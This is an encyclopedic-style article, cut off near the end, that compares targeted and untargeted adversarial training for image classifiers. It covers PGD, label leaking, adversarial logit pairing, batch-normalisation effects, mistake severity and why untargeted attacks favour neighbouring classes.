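# Targeted and Untargeted Adversarial Training: How the Attacker's Target Class Shapes a Model's Mistakes

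## Adversarial training and the two kinds of attacker

Adversarial training is a way to make a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, harder to fool. During training, an attacking algorithm makes a small change to each input that is likely to make the model answer wrongly. The model then learns from the altered input with the correct label. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, after discovering that a change too slight for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a confident wrong one.

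Most adversarial training uses an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack pushes the input toward one particular wrong class, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat. With either attack, the model is trained on the altered picture with its correct label, "cat". But the two attacks alter the picture differently, and a model learns to resist the kinds of alterations it was trained on, so the choice of target may affect which mistakes the model still makes after training.

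### Scores, loss and the attacker's budget

For every input a classifier computes one number per class, the class's score or *logit*, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Training also needs a measure of how badly the model did on an image whose true class is $y$. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$. It is zero if the model gives the true class a probability of 1, about 0.69 at a probability of one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Standard training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, in small steps that lower the average loss over the training images.

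Adversarial training uses a smooth loss as a surrogate, or substitute, for the number of errors, which is closer to what people care about. An error count jumps from 0 to 1 when one score overtakes another and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient (direction of steepest increase) for the training algorithm to follow. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that this substitution is sound for the model but risky for the attacker.

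The loss has a gradient with respect to the image's pixels as well as the model's parameters, so an attacker with access to the model can compute which way to move each pixel to raise the loss. An adversarial example is an image that the attacker has changed slightly and that the model now gets wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) gave the first formal statement of the problem, in a targeted form: given an image $x$ and a chosen label $l$, find the smallest change $r$ for which the classifier outputs $l$ on $x + r$.

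Solving that problem was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced it with a single step. They compute the gradient of the loss once, then shift every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the gradient's sign. A shift equal to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record was enough to change one network's answer on a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers usually divide into 1,000 classes. They explain this effect using a linear score with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large for an image with many thousands of pixels even when $\epsilon$ is small.

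This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the common choices. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, move by up to 8. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, which combines the changes across the whole image. A budget of 1, which is modest in the $\ell_2$ norm, is enormous in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

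### One loss, two opponents

The single-step attack took little enough computation to run during training. Goodfellow and his co-authors weighted the losses on unaltered and attacked images equally, and they kept generating new attacks as the model changed. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked test images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained on attacked images alone and wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

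$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right].$$

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker takes the current model $f_\theta$ and an image $x$ and looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that makes the loss on the true class $y$ as large as possible. In the outer part, training then adjusts $\theta$ to make that worst loss, averaged over the data (the $\mathbb{E}$), as small as possible. This formulation is attractive because a small worst loss on an image would guarantee that no permitted change fools the model on that image.

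Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on $y$ with respect to the image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, return to the nearest permitted point. Then go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

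In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the return to the budget, one round is

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(i)}), y)\right).$$

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the step usually follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, rather than its sign. After the last round, training updates the model's parameters to lower the loss at the point where the attack ended. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, which suggests that a single run usually does about as well as many.

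Their main test was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in 10 classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The attack used in training took 7 steps of size 2. After standard training, their larger network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. When the same network was trained against the single-step attack instead, it classified 95.1% of test images correctly under that attack but none under PGD. It had learned to handle only a narrow family of altered images. What a model gains from adversarial training therefore depends on the attack used in training, and attacks can differ in their target as well as their strength.

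### Giving the attacker a target

A targeted attacker starts from a wrong class $t$ and looks for the change that makes the model most confident in it. Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, write the resulting training problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\, y)\right], \qquad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t).$$

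In targeted adversarial training, the model is still trained to lower the loss on the true class $y$, but the attacker minimises the loss on the target class $t$ instead of maximising the loss on $y$. In PGD, this means swapping the label and flipping the sign of the step, so that each step goes down the gradient of the loss on $t$. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) puts both attackers into one template, in which the attacker minimises either the loss on the target or the negative of the loss on the true class.

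With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because making the single wrong class more probable makes the true class less probable. With three or more classes, they can differ. For an image of a cat, a change that raises the probability of "truck" may take most of it from "dog" and leave "cat" almost unchanged. The model and a targeted attacker therefore no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions. The min-max problem becomes a two-level (or bilevel) problem, in which the model minimises one objective given the attacker's solution of another. This also weakens the mathematical case for the usual gradient updates.

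A targeted attack has a stricter goal than an untargeted one, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. Every successful targeted attack is therefore also a successful untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner test models with three kinds of target: a random wrong class, the wrong class that is easiest to reach, and the one that is hardest. They regard the untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the closest result. The easiest target is usually the most useful for testing a finished model because it exposes the weakest point. The choice is less obvious during training, because the target determines which confusion the model is trained to resist.

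### A cat, a dog and a truck

Suppose, as an invented example, that an image of a cat consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 0. The model's score for cat is always 1, its score for dog is $0.6 + x_1$, and its score for truck is $-0.5 + 2x_2$. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, so it can move the image to any point within a distance of 0.5 from the origin.

The margin of a wrong class is its score minus the score of the true class, and the model misclassifies the image as soon as any margin is positive. At the start, the dog margin is −0.4 and the truck margin is −1.5, but the truck score responds twice as fast to a change in the image.

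| Attack | Image after attack | Dog score | Truck score | Prediction | Loss on cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.60 | −0.50 | cat | 0.638 |
| Maximise the dog margin | (0.5, 0) | 1.10 | −0.50 | dog | 0.845 |
| Maximise the truck margin | (0, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.50 | cat | 0.823 |
| One untargeted gradient step | (0.42, 0.28) | 1.02 | 0.05 | dog | 0.877 |
| Highest loss within the budget | (0.37, 0.33) | 0.97 | 0.17 | cat | 0.879 |

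The dog attack spends the whole budget on $x_1$ and succeeds with a little to spare, since a budget of 0.4 would have brought dog level with cat. The truck attack spends it all on $x_2$. It moves its margin twice as far and still falls short, because truck overtakes cat only when the budget exceeds 0.75. (Minimising the cross-entropy loss on truck, as in the formula of Abreu and her co-authors, ends close by, at about (−0.09, 0.49). Pushing the dog score down also makes truck more probable. The model still predicts cat.)

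The untargeted attacker names no class, but its step goes further in the dog direction than in the truck direction. At the origin, the gradient of the loss is about (0.35, 0.24), since each wrong class counts in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. Scaled to a length of 0.5, the step is (0.42, 0.28), which raises dog's score slightly above cat's. An untargeted attack therefore tends to move toward the nearest class, but not always. If the truck score rose a little over three times as fast as the dog score, the step would tilt toward truck even though dog was still the nearer class.

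The last row of the table is less expected, because further gradient steps would carry the image to about (0.37, 0.33), where the loss reaches its maximum but the model predicts cat again. The loss rises as cat loses probability to dog and truck combined, but the model makes an error only if one of them becomes more probable than cat. The risk that Robey and colleagues have in mind is that an attacker can maximise the loss perfectly and still miss an adversarial example within its budget.

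The failed truck attack is also useful for training. Training labels the image at (0, 0.5) "cat" and finds a loss of 0.823, compared with 0.638 for the unaltered image, so there is more to correct. The attack also changes how the correction is divided among the wrong classes. With cross-entropy loss, an update pushes each wrong class's score down in proportion to that class's probability on the image. Those probabilities are 0.35 for dog and 0.12 for truck on the unaltered image, 0.47 and 0.10 after the dog attack, and 0.29 and 0.27 after the truck attack. So the truck attack more than doubles the downward push on truck without ever fooling the model. This is one way the choice of target could shape a model's later mistakes, whether or not the attack succeeds.

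This does depend on the attack making some progress toward its target. If the target class is so remote that the budget barely raises its probability, the model trains on something close to the original image. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, Abreu and colleagues found that targeted attacks succeeded much less often than untargeted ones early in training, so they switched to a budget of 2.5. Any comparison between the two kinds of training has to account for this, since targeted and untargeted attacks with equal budgets don't produce equally hard images.

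### Counting mistakes and weighing them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specific attack and budget. Both the attack and the budget matter, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust. The network that scored 95.1% against one attack scored zero against another.

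For this reason, researchers often report robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as an untargeted variant of PGD, a targeted variant of PGD with a different loss, a second targeted attack (FAB), and the Square Attack, which searches without gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. Half of this standard test for untargeted robustness therefore consists of targeted attacks. As in the cat example, aiming at the wrong classes one at a time can find errors that raising the loss misses.

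For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The 98 models in that category averaged 87.49% and 53.44%. Bunzel also compared each model's clean accuracy with that of a standard-trained model of the same or a closely related design. On average, the adversarially trained models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, where the budget was half as large, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs in 20 broader groups called superclasses.

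A model's average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on some classes. Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class where the model does worst or, when there are many classes, on the worst tenth of them. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy under PGD averaged 52.12% but was only 24.2% and 30.9% on its two hardest classes. When they changed the training labels to favour the correct class more sharply for hard classes, those two figures rose to 30.2% and 39.1%, while the average changed by only a quarter of a point. Gaps of this size between classes are common. *GF-Score* (2026) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy differed by more than 30 points from class to class.

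A confusion matrix records what the model predicted when it was wrong, which none of these measures do. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell holds the number of test images with that combination. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. If training against attacks that target the truck class makes a model less likely to predict "truck", the total in the truck column will fall, even if accuracy stays the same.

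A table for 100 classes has 9,900 cells off the diagonal, so researchers who study the kinds of mistakes a model makes usually summarize them in one number. Mistake severity is the average distance in meaning between the predicted class and the true class, counting only mistakes. The distances generally come from a tree of categories such as WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific and is the source of ImageNet's classes. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) define the severity of a mistake as the height in the tree of the lowest category that contains both classes. They found that newer well-known ImageNet classifiers made far fewer mistakes than older ones, but that their mistakes were about as severe. Abreu and her co-authors use two related measures on CIFAR-100: the closeness of the two classes in WordNet, and the share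 of mistakes that fall in the right superclass.

Averaging only over mistakes has a serious weakness, which can be shown with invented counts. Two models each classify 1,000 test images. A mistake is mild, with a distance of 1, if the predicted class is in the same superclass as the true class, and severe, with a distance of 3, if it is not.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild mistakes | 60 | 150 |
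| Severe mistakes | 40 | 50 |
| All mistakes | 100 | 200 |
| Average distance per mistake | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Share of mistakes in the right superclass | 60% | 75% |
| Average distance per test image | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Model B makes more mistakes of both kinds, and nobody would prefer it, yet it has the better mistake severity and the better superclass figure. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) give the general rule in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that adding mistakes improves the average whenever the new ones are milder, on average, than the existing ones. Model B's extra 100 mistakes have an average distance of 1.2, which lowers the overall average from 1.8 to 1.5.

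Karthik and colleagues examined classifiers that other researchers had built to make milder mistakes. They found that, at the settings with the best severity scores, these classifiers had mostly added mild mistakes and removed few severe ones. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reports that, on a large subset of ImageNet, some methods had lower severity than its own but made many more mistakes at every level of the tree. Karthik and his co-authors recommend averaging the distance over all test images, counting a correct answer as zero, as in the last row of the table. This advice is especially relevant to adversarially trained models, which usually make more mistakes on unaltered images, so their severity scores are hard to interpret without their accuracy.

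## Least-likely and random target classes on ImageNet

The first adversarial training on ImageNet, in 2016, used targeted attacks, partly because of the classes themselves. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are near-duplicates, such as breeds of sled dog, and an untargeted attack can succeed by turning one breed into another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called such mistakes "uninteresting". They proposed pushing each image toward its least likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest probability:

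$$t = \arg\min_k \, p_k(x).$$

A well-trained model usually gives its lowest probability to a class quite unlike the true one, so a successful attack targeting that class makes the model mistake a dog for, say, an airplane. Untargeted attacks were considered good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten easily distinguished classes.

This argument concerns which mistakes are worth studying and doesn't imply that using target classes improves training. An unexpected result in the same researchers' next paper provided a reason to train with them.

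### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet with single-step attacks. They also tried multi-step attacks, which took far more computation and brought no benefit. They compared the untargeted single-step attack from 2014 with a targeted version, which takes one step down the gradient of the loss on the target class.

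The model trained on untargeted attacks was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. It correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered test images, but 86.2% of images attacked with a budget of 2 (on the 0–255 scale) and 88.7% with a budget of 8.

The researchers called the cause label leaking. An untargeted attacker needs the true label to compute the gradient, and a single step turns that gradient into a simple, predictable pattern of pixel changes. Suppose the model would normally mistake a certain husky for a malamute. The attacker uses the true label to add a pattern that makes "husky" less probable. After training on many images labelled "husky" with such patterns, the model can recognise the pattern and answer correctly without recognising the dog. By the paper's definition, a label has leaked if the model classifies the image correctly when the attacker used the true label,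 but wrongly when the attacker did not.

Targeting the least likely class prevents this label leaking. The attacker chooses the target from the model's prediction, so the alteration adds no information about the true label that wasn't already in the image. When this attack was used in both training and testing, accuracy was, as expected, higher on unaltered images (77.3%) than on attacked ones (72.0% to 73.4%). *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) makes the same argument about label leaking but targets the most confusing wrong class.

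Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking, a problem with single-step attacks, disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because those alter images in more varied ways. It is therefore not a reason to avoid untargeted PGD training, which Mądry and colleagues introduced the following year. Label leaking was also easy to miss on small datasets. In the MNIST classifier from the 2014 paper, at most 79 of 10,000 test labels leaked, and the attack caused many more errors than that.

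A comparison of training attacks after 90,000 training steps shows how much the choice of target mattered. The models were tested against the untargeted single-step attack, so label leaking inflates the result in the second row.

| Single-step attack used in training | Unaltered images | Budget 2 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Untargeted, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 83.2% |
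| Untargeted, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Random target | 76.4% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Least likely target | 76.3% | 72.9% | 72.2% |

Random and least-likely targets gave almost the same results, so there is no sign here that training on targets far from the true class produces a better model than training on random ones. With 1,000 classes, a random target is usually far from the true class too.

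The result in the predicted-label row is harder to explain. This untargeted attack moves away from the class the model predicts instead of the true class, so it doesn't use the true label directly, but it doesn't introduce a target either. If leaking were the whole problem, training with this attack should have worked about as well as training with the targeted ones. It preserved accuracy on unaltered images but added only about three points of robustness. Targets therefore seem to have done more than hide the label, though the experiment doesn't show what.

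### How many attacked images to use

For their main experiments, Kurakin and colleagues used the least likely class. In each batch of 32 training images, they replaced some images with attacked versions and gave each of these 0.3 times the weight of an unaltered image. They also drew a new budget, up to 16, for every attacked image, because a model trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. Varying the number of attacked images gave these accuracies under the single-step, least-likely-class attack:

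| Attacked images per batch of 32 | Unaltered images | Budget 2 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Including four attacked images in each batch more than doubled accuracy against attacks with a budget of 2, without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Using more than 16 barely improved robustness further and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than a percentage point, so the researchers chose 16.

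These figures greatly overstate the model's robustness, because the test used the same single-step attack as the training. When the attacker took many small steps toward the least likely class, the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell to 29.1% at a budget of 2 and 1.5% at a budget of 16. A model with standard training scored 23.3% and 0.7%. Under a multi-step untargeted attack with a budget of 16, the adversarially trained model did slightly worse than the standard one, at 23.2% against 25.9%.

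*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) examined this model and attributed its single-step scores to gradient masking. Training had bent the loss surface around each image so that the gradient no longer pointed toward adversarial examples. A single step along that gradient misses them, but an attacker who takes many small steps can still find them. The rise from 31.5% to 71.7% therefore shows improved resistance to only one weak attack.

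### Adversarial logit pairing

Two years later, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) brought multi-step PGD training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They again mixed attacked and unaltered images, and they used targeted attacks for all of their ImageNet training and testing. They considered accuracy under targeted attacks more meaningful because ImageNet has near-duplicate classes, and an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of dog for a similar one.

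Their new method adds a penalty to the training loss. Ordinary adversarial training gives an image $x_i$ and its attacked version $x'_i$ the same label, but nothing in the loss reflects the fact that they are almost the same picture. Logit pairing also pushes the model to give them similar scores on every class. For a batch of $m$ images, with $z(x)$ for the list of scores, the penalty is

$$\lambda \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| z(x_i) - z(x'_i) \right\|_2^2,$$

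where $\lambda$ sets its strength. At a budget of 16, robust accuracy rose from 3.9% without the penalty to 27.9% with it. The attacks in this test aimed at random or least likely classes and took at most 10 steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye soon undermined that result. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), they attacked the released model with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. With random targets, the attack made the model predict the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images, and the model classified only 0.6% correctly. With no target, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The method's inventors accepted these results but replied that their own figures came from different, unreleased models.

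Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the use of targets in training, since the attacker no longer maximises the loss that the model minimises. But their measurements can't show that targets caused the model's failure, because it failed against both targeted and untargeted attacks. A more likely cause is that the training attack took too few steps. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, rebuilt logit pairing with random targets throughout. Their model's accuracy under a 2,000-step attack was 3.3% after training against 10-step attacks and 23.0% after training against 30-step attacks.

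### Unaltered images in the same batch

Xie and Yuille also tested whether training batches should include unaltered images. They trained ResNet-152, a larger classifier, with a budget of 16. The 30-step training attack and the 2,000-step test attack each targeted a class drawn at random from the 1,000.

| Training images | Unaltered images | 10-step attack | 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
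| Attacked and unaltered | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Attacked only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Both, normalised separately | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Both, with group normalisation | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

Removing the unaltered images nearly doubled robust accuracy under the strong attack but lowered clean accuracy by almost 16 points. Under the 10-step attack, the mixed batch looked better. This may be why Kurakin and his co-authors, who used a single-step attack for their comparison, saw no benefit in filling more than half of a batch with attacked images.

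The last two rows of the table suggest that batch normalisation caused more of the trouble than the unaltered images did. Batch normalisation rescales each internal feature by its mean and variance across the batch. Attacked and unaltered images had quite different means and variances, so statistics computed over the mixture fitted neither group well. When Xie and Yuille kept separate statistics for the two groups and used those of the attacked images at test time, mixed training gave nearly as much robustness as training on attacked images alone. Group normalisation, which treats each image by itself, worked equally well and kept more accuracy on unaltered images.

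The finding did not hold with a budget of 8 instead of 16, where a model trained on mixed batches with ordinary batch normalisation was also robust to strong attacks. Xie and Yuille suggest that the two groups of images are more alike at the smaller budget.

Switching from mixed batches to training only on attacked images changed robust accuracy by 18 points, even though the rule for choosing the target stayed the same. When targeted and untargeted training give different results, the cause may therefore be something else that differs between the experiments.

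### Does resisting a random target prevent other errors?

The 39.2% in the table is the share of images that the model still classified correctly while an attacker pushed them toward a random class. With 999 wrong classes, a random draw will rarely pick one of the few that lie close to the image, so an attacker who accepts any error may succeed much more often.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) tested the same ImageNet models with untargeted and targeted attacks. The untargeted attack raised the margin of whichever wrong class currently had the highest score, and the targeted attack raised the margin of one random class. Both took 200 steps and started from 20 random points. The table gives the results for three methods: adversarial training; adversarial training with added "denoising" layers, which smooth the network's internal features;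 and the paper's own method, which penalises the model if its loss is far from linear near a training image.

| Budget and method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255, with denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255, local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255, adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
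| 16/255, with denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255, local linearity | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

The last two columns measure different things. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the chosen class, so a success rate of 0.5% does not mean that the model classified the other 99.5% of images correctly. Its accuracy was only 69.2% before any attack.

The success rate does, however, give a rough idea of how many wrong classes are within reach. If a random target works 0.5% of the time, the attacker can reach about 5 of the 999 wrong classes for an average image. That is few enough to make random-target attacks look harmless, yet the untargeted attack still brought accuracy down from 69.2% to 39.7%. At a budget of 16/255, a success rate of 40% corresponds to about 400 reachable classes, and very few images have none. (The lower estimate is especially uncertain, because Qin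 and colleagues used only the first 1,000 test images and 0.5% of those is five images.)

For the denoising network, targeted and untargeted attacks can also be compared by accuracy alone. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, reported 42.6% accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD. According to Xie and Yuille, that test used random targets. Qin and colleagues measured 7.5% for the published model under an untargeted attack with the same perturbation budget. The two tests used different images. The untargeted attack also used fewer steps, so a longer search can't explain the lower accuracy.

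Robustness to random targets is therefore poor evidence of robustness to errors in general. The local-linearity model was trained without a target class and has the same gap at 16/255 as the other two, so the gap doesn't show that training on random targets caused the weakness. Isolating the effect of the training target would require training two networks that differ only in whether the training attack uses random targets or no target, then testing each against both kinds of attack. None of these ImageNet studies did this with multi-step attacks.

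The budget of 16/255 also makes the results harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues found visible changes in the attacked images. In a photograph of a bobsled, the attack had erased the curb of the track and added faint shapes to the white background. They suspect that this budget is too large for a fair test.

### The dispute over which attack is stronger

Researchers have disagreed about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger, but they have often meant different things by "stronger". Carlini and Wagner described the untargeted attack as the less accurate of the two, while Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) later wrote in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that targeted attacks are "much weaker". In their competition, attackers had to use ImageNet-like images to fool models they could not inspect. The best untargeted entry caused an error in 78% of cases,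 and the best targeted entry produced its chosen class in 40%. A targeted entry earned nothing for causing some other error, so this gap partly reflects stricter scoring.

Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, compared targeted and untargeted attacks by measuring accuracy under each. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a small network with standard training fell from 84.3% to 44.9% under PGD with random targets, and to 10.9% under untargeted PGD. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 96.4% with random targets and to 90.7% with untargeted PGD. Lindqvist concluded that untargeted attacks are much stronger.

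The evidence for such a general conclusion is thin. Lindqvist made the comparison on small, undefended networks with ten classes, chose targets only at random, and started PGD from the original image instead of a random point nearby. One version of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 85.7%, which suggests that the attack was not working.

In ImageNet measurements from 2016, by contrast, the targeted attack was stronger. Against Inception v3 with standard training and a budget of 16, the multi-step attack targeting the least likely class reduced accuracy to 0.7%, while the multi-step untargeted attack reduced it to 25.9%. Adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly all of these images, but the untargeted attack failed to find many of them.

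The order changed again when Kurakin and colleagues used the altered images to attack a second, separately trained copy of the network. Of the images that had fooled the first copy, 46% of the untargeted ones also fooled the second, compared with 13% of those aimed at the least likely class. So a targeted attack can be better than an untargeted one at finding errors in a model the attacker can inspect, but worse at fooling a model the attacker can't. Engstrom and colleagues state that an attacker who can produce any chosen class is stronger than one who can only cause errors, but a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks.

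ImageNet testing in 2025 and 2026 follows that rule. RobustBench tests ImageNet models with AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget common in 2018, and counts any wrong answer against the model. The random-target scores of 2018 and 2019 are therefore not comparable with current ones. The objection about sled dogs still applies, because mistaking a husky for a malamute lowers robust accuracy as much as mistaking it for an airplane.

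## Why untargeted attacks mostly push images into a neighbouring class

An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, but the wrong answers are far from random. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and Pintor, 2021) studied altered images generated with one model that also fooled another. In 71% of cases, the wrong answer was one of the five most likely classes for the unaltered image.

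Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar concentration on CIFAR-10. They ran an untargeted attack on adversarially trained models and averaged the confusion matrices. Most errors were between a few pairs of classes, usually in both directions. The models mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats, and did the same with cars and trucks. Planes and ships were also a common pair, as were deer and frogs. These classes are less similar in meaning, but their photographs often share a background.

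The attack itself might have produced this pattern by always pushing images toward the same few classes and missing errors elsewhere. Schwinn and colleagues therefore built an attack that tries more classes by rescaling the model's scores and adding random noise to them. It lowered accuracy more than the best existing attack on all 19 models they tested, but by no more than one percentage point on 16 of them. For most of these models, the usual attack therefore misses few errors by concentrating on neighbouring classes.

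### What pulls the image

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, argue that untargeted attacks have targets in effect, and that the gradient of the loss shows why. The last layer of a classifier receives an internal representation of the image, a list of numbers $h$. Each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$, and its score is $w_k \cdot h$. The cross-entropy loss is then

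$$L = -w_y \cdot h + \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h},$$

and its gradient with respect to the representation is

$$\nabla_h L = -w_y + \sum_j p_j w_j = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \,(w_j - w_y).$$

The last step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. Moving along the vector $w_j - w_y$ raises the margin of class $j$ fastest. An untargeted step therefore adds up the directions toward all the wrong classes, weighting each by its probability, as in the invented example of a cat image made of two numbers. The attack backpropagates this gradient through the network to the pixels.

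Hou and colleagues state a slightly different result, their Lemma 1:

$$\nabla_h L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j w_j.$$

This leaves out $-(1-p_y)\,w_y$, the push away from the true class's own weight vector. They justify the omission by assuming a perfect model, with $p_y = 1$, but then every other probability is zero and the whole gradient vanishes. For any real model, the missing coefficient $1-p_y$ equals the sum of all the others.

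Their main conclusion still holds, because the missing term doesn't change which wrong class has the largest weight. But leaving it out hides what the two-number example showed, that a more distant class can pull harder if its score responds faster. Similar classes tend to have similar weight vectors, so $w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}$ is short and $w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{cat}}$ is long. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1, dog's is at 30° to cat's and truck's is at 90°, and the image's representation points the same way as cat's. The two differences have lengths 0.52 and 1.41, so truck pulls as hard as dog once it has a little over a third of dog's probability. If the representation has length 5, dog is 76 times as probable as truck and pulls much harder. If it has length 1, dog is only 2.4 times as probable, and truck pulls slightly harder. So the nearest class is the effective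 target only when probability falls steeply with distance.

A class could also get a high probability because its weight vector is long, even if the class doesn't resemble the true one. Hou and colleagues checked this on three CIFAR-10 networks with standard training. In each network, the longest vector was at most about 7% longer than the shortest, so the ranking of the wrong classes depends mainly on angles.

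Their attack results fit the argument. Under 20-step untargeted PGD, a network with standard training classified over 40% of dog images as cats. If the attack had spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, that figure would have been at most about 11%.

### Self-paced reweighting

Hou and colleagues used this finding to design a training method, self-paced adversarial training (SPAT), that works hardest on separating similar classes. The training attack is still untargeted. What changes is the loss that the model minimises, which has two terms:

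$$L_{\text{SPAT}} = L_{\text{acc}} + 6\,L_{\text{rob}}.$$

The first term is a modified cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. It fixes the length of every weight vector at 1 and the length of the representation at $s$, so the score of class $k$ is $s\cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the representation and that class's weight vector. It then multiplies each score by a factor:

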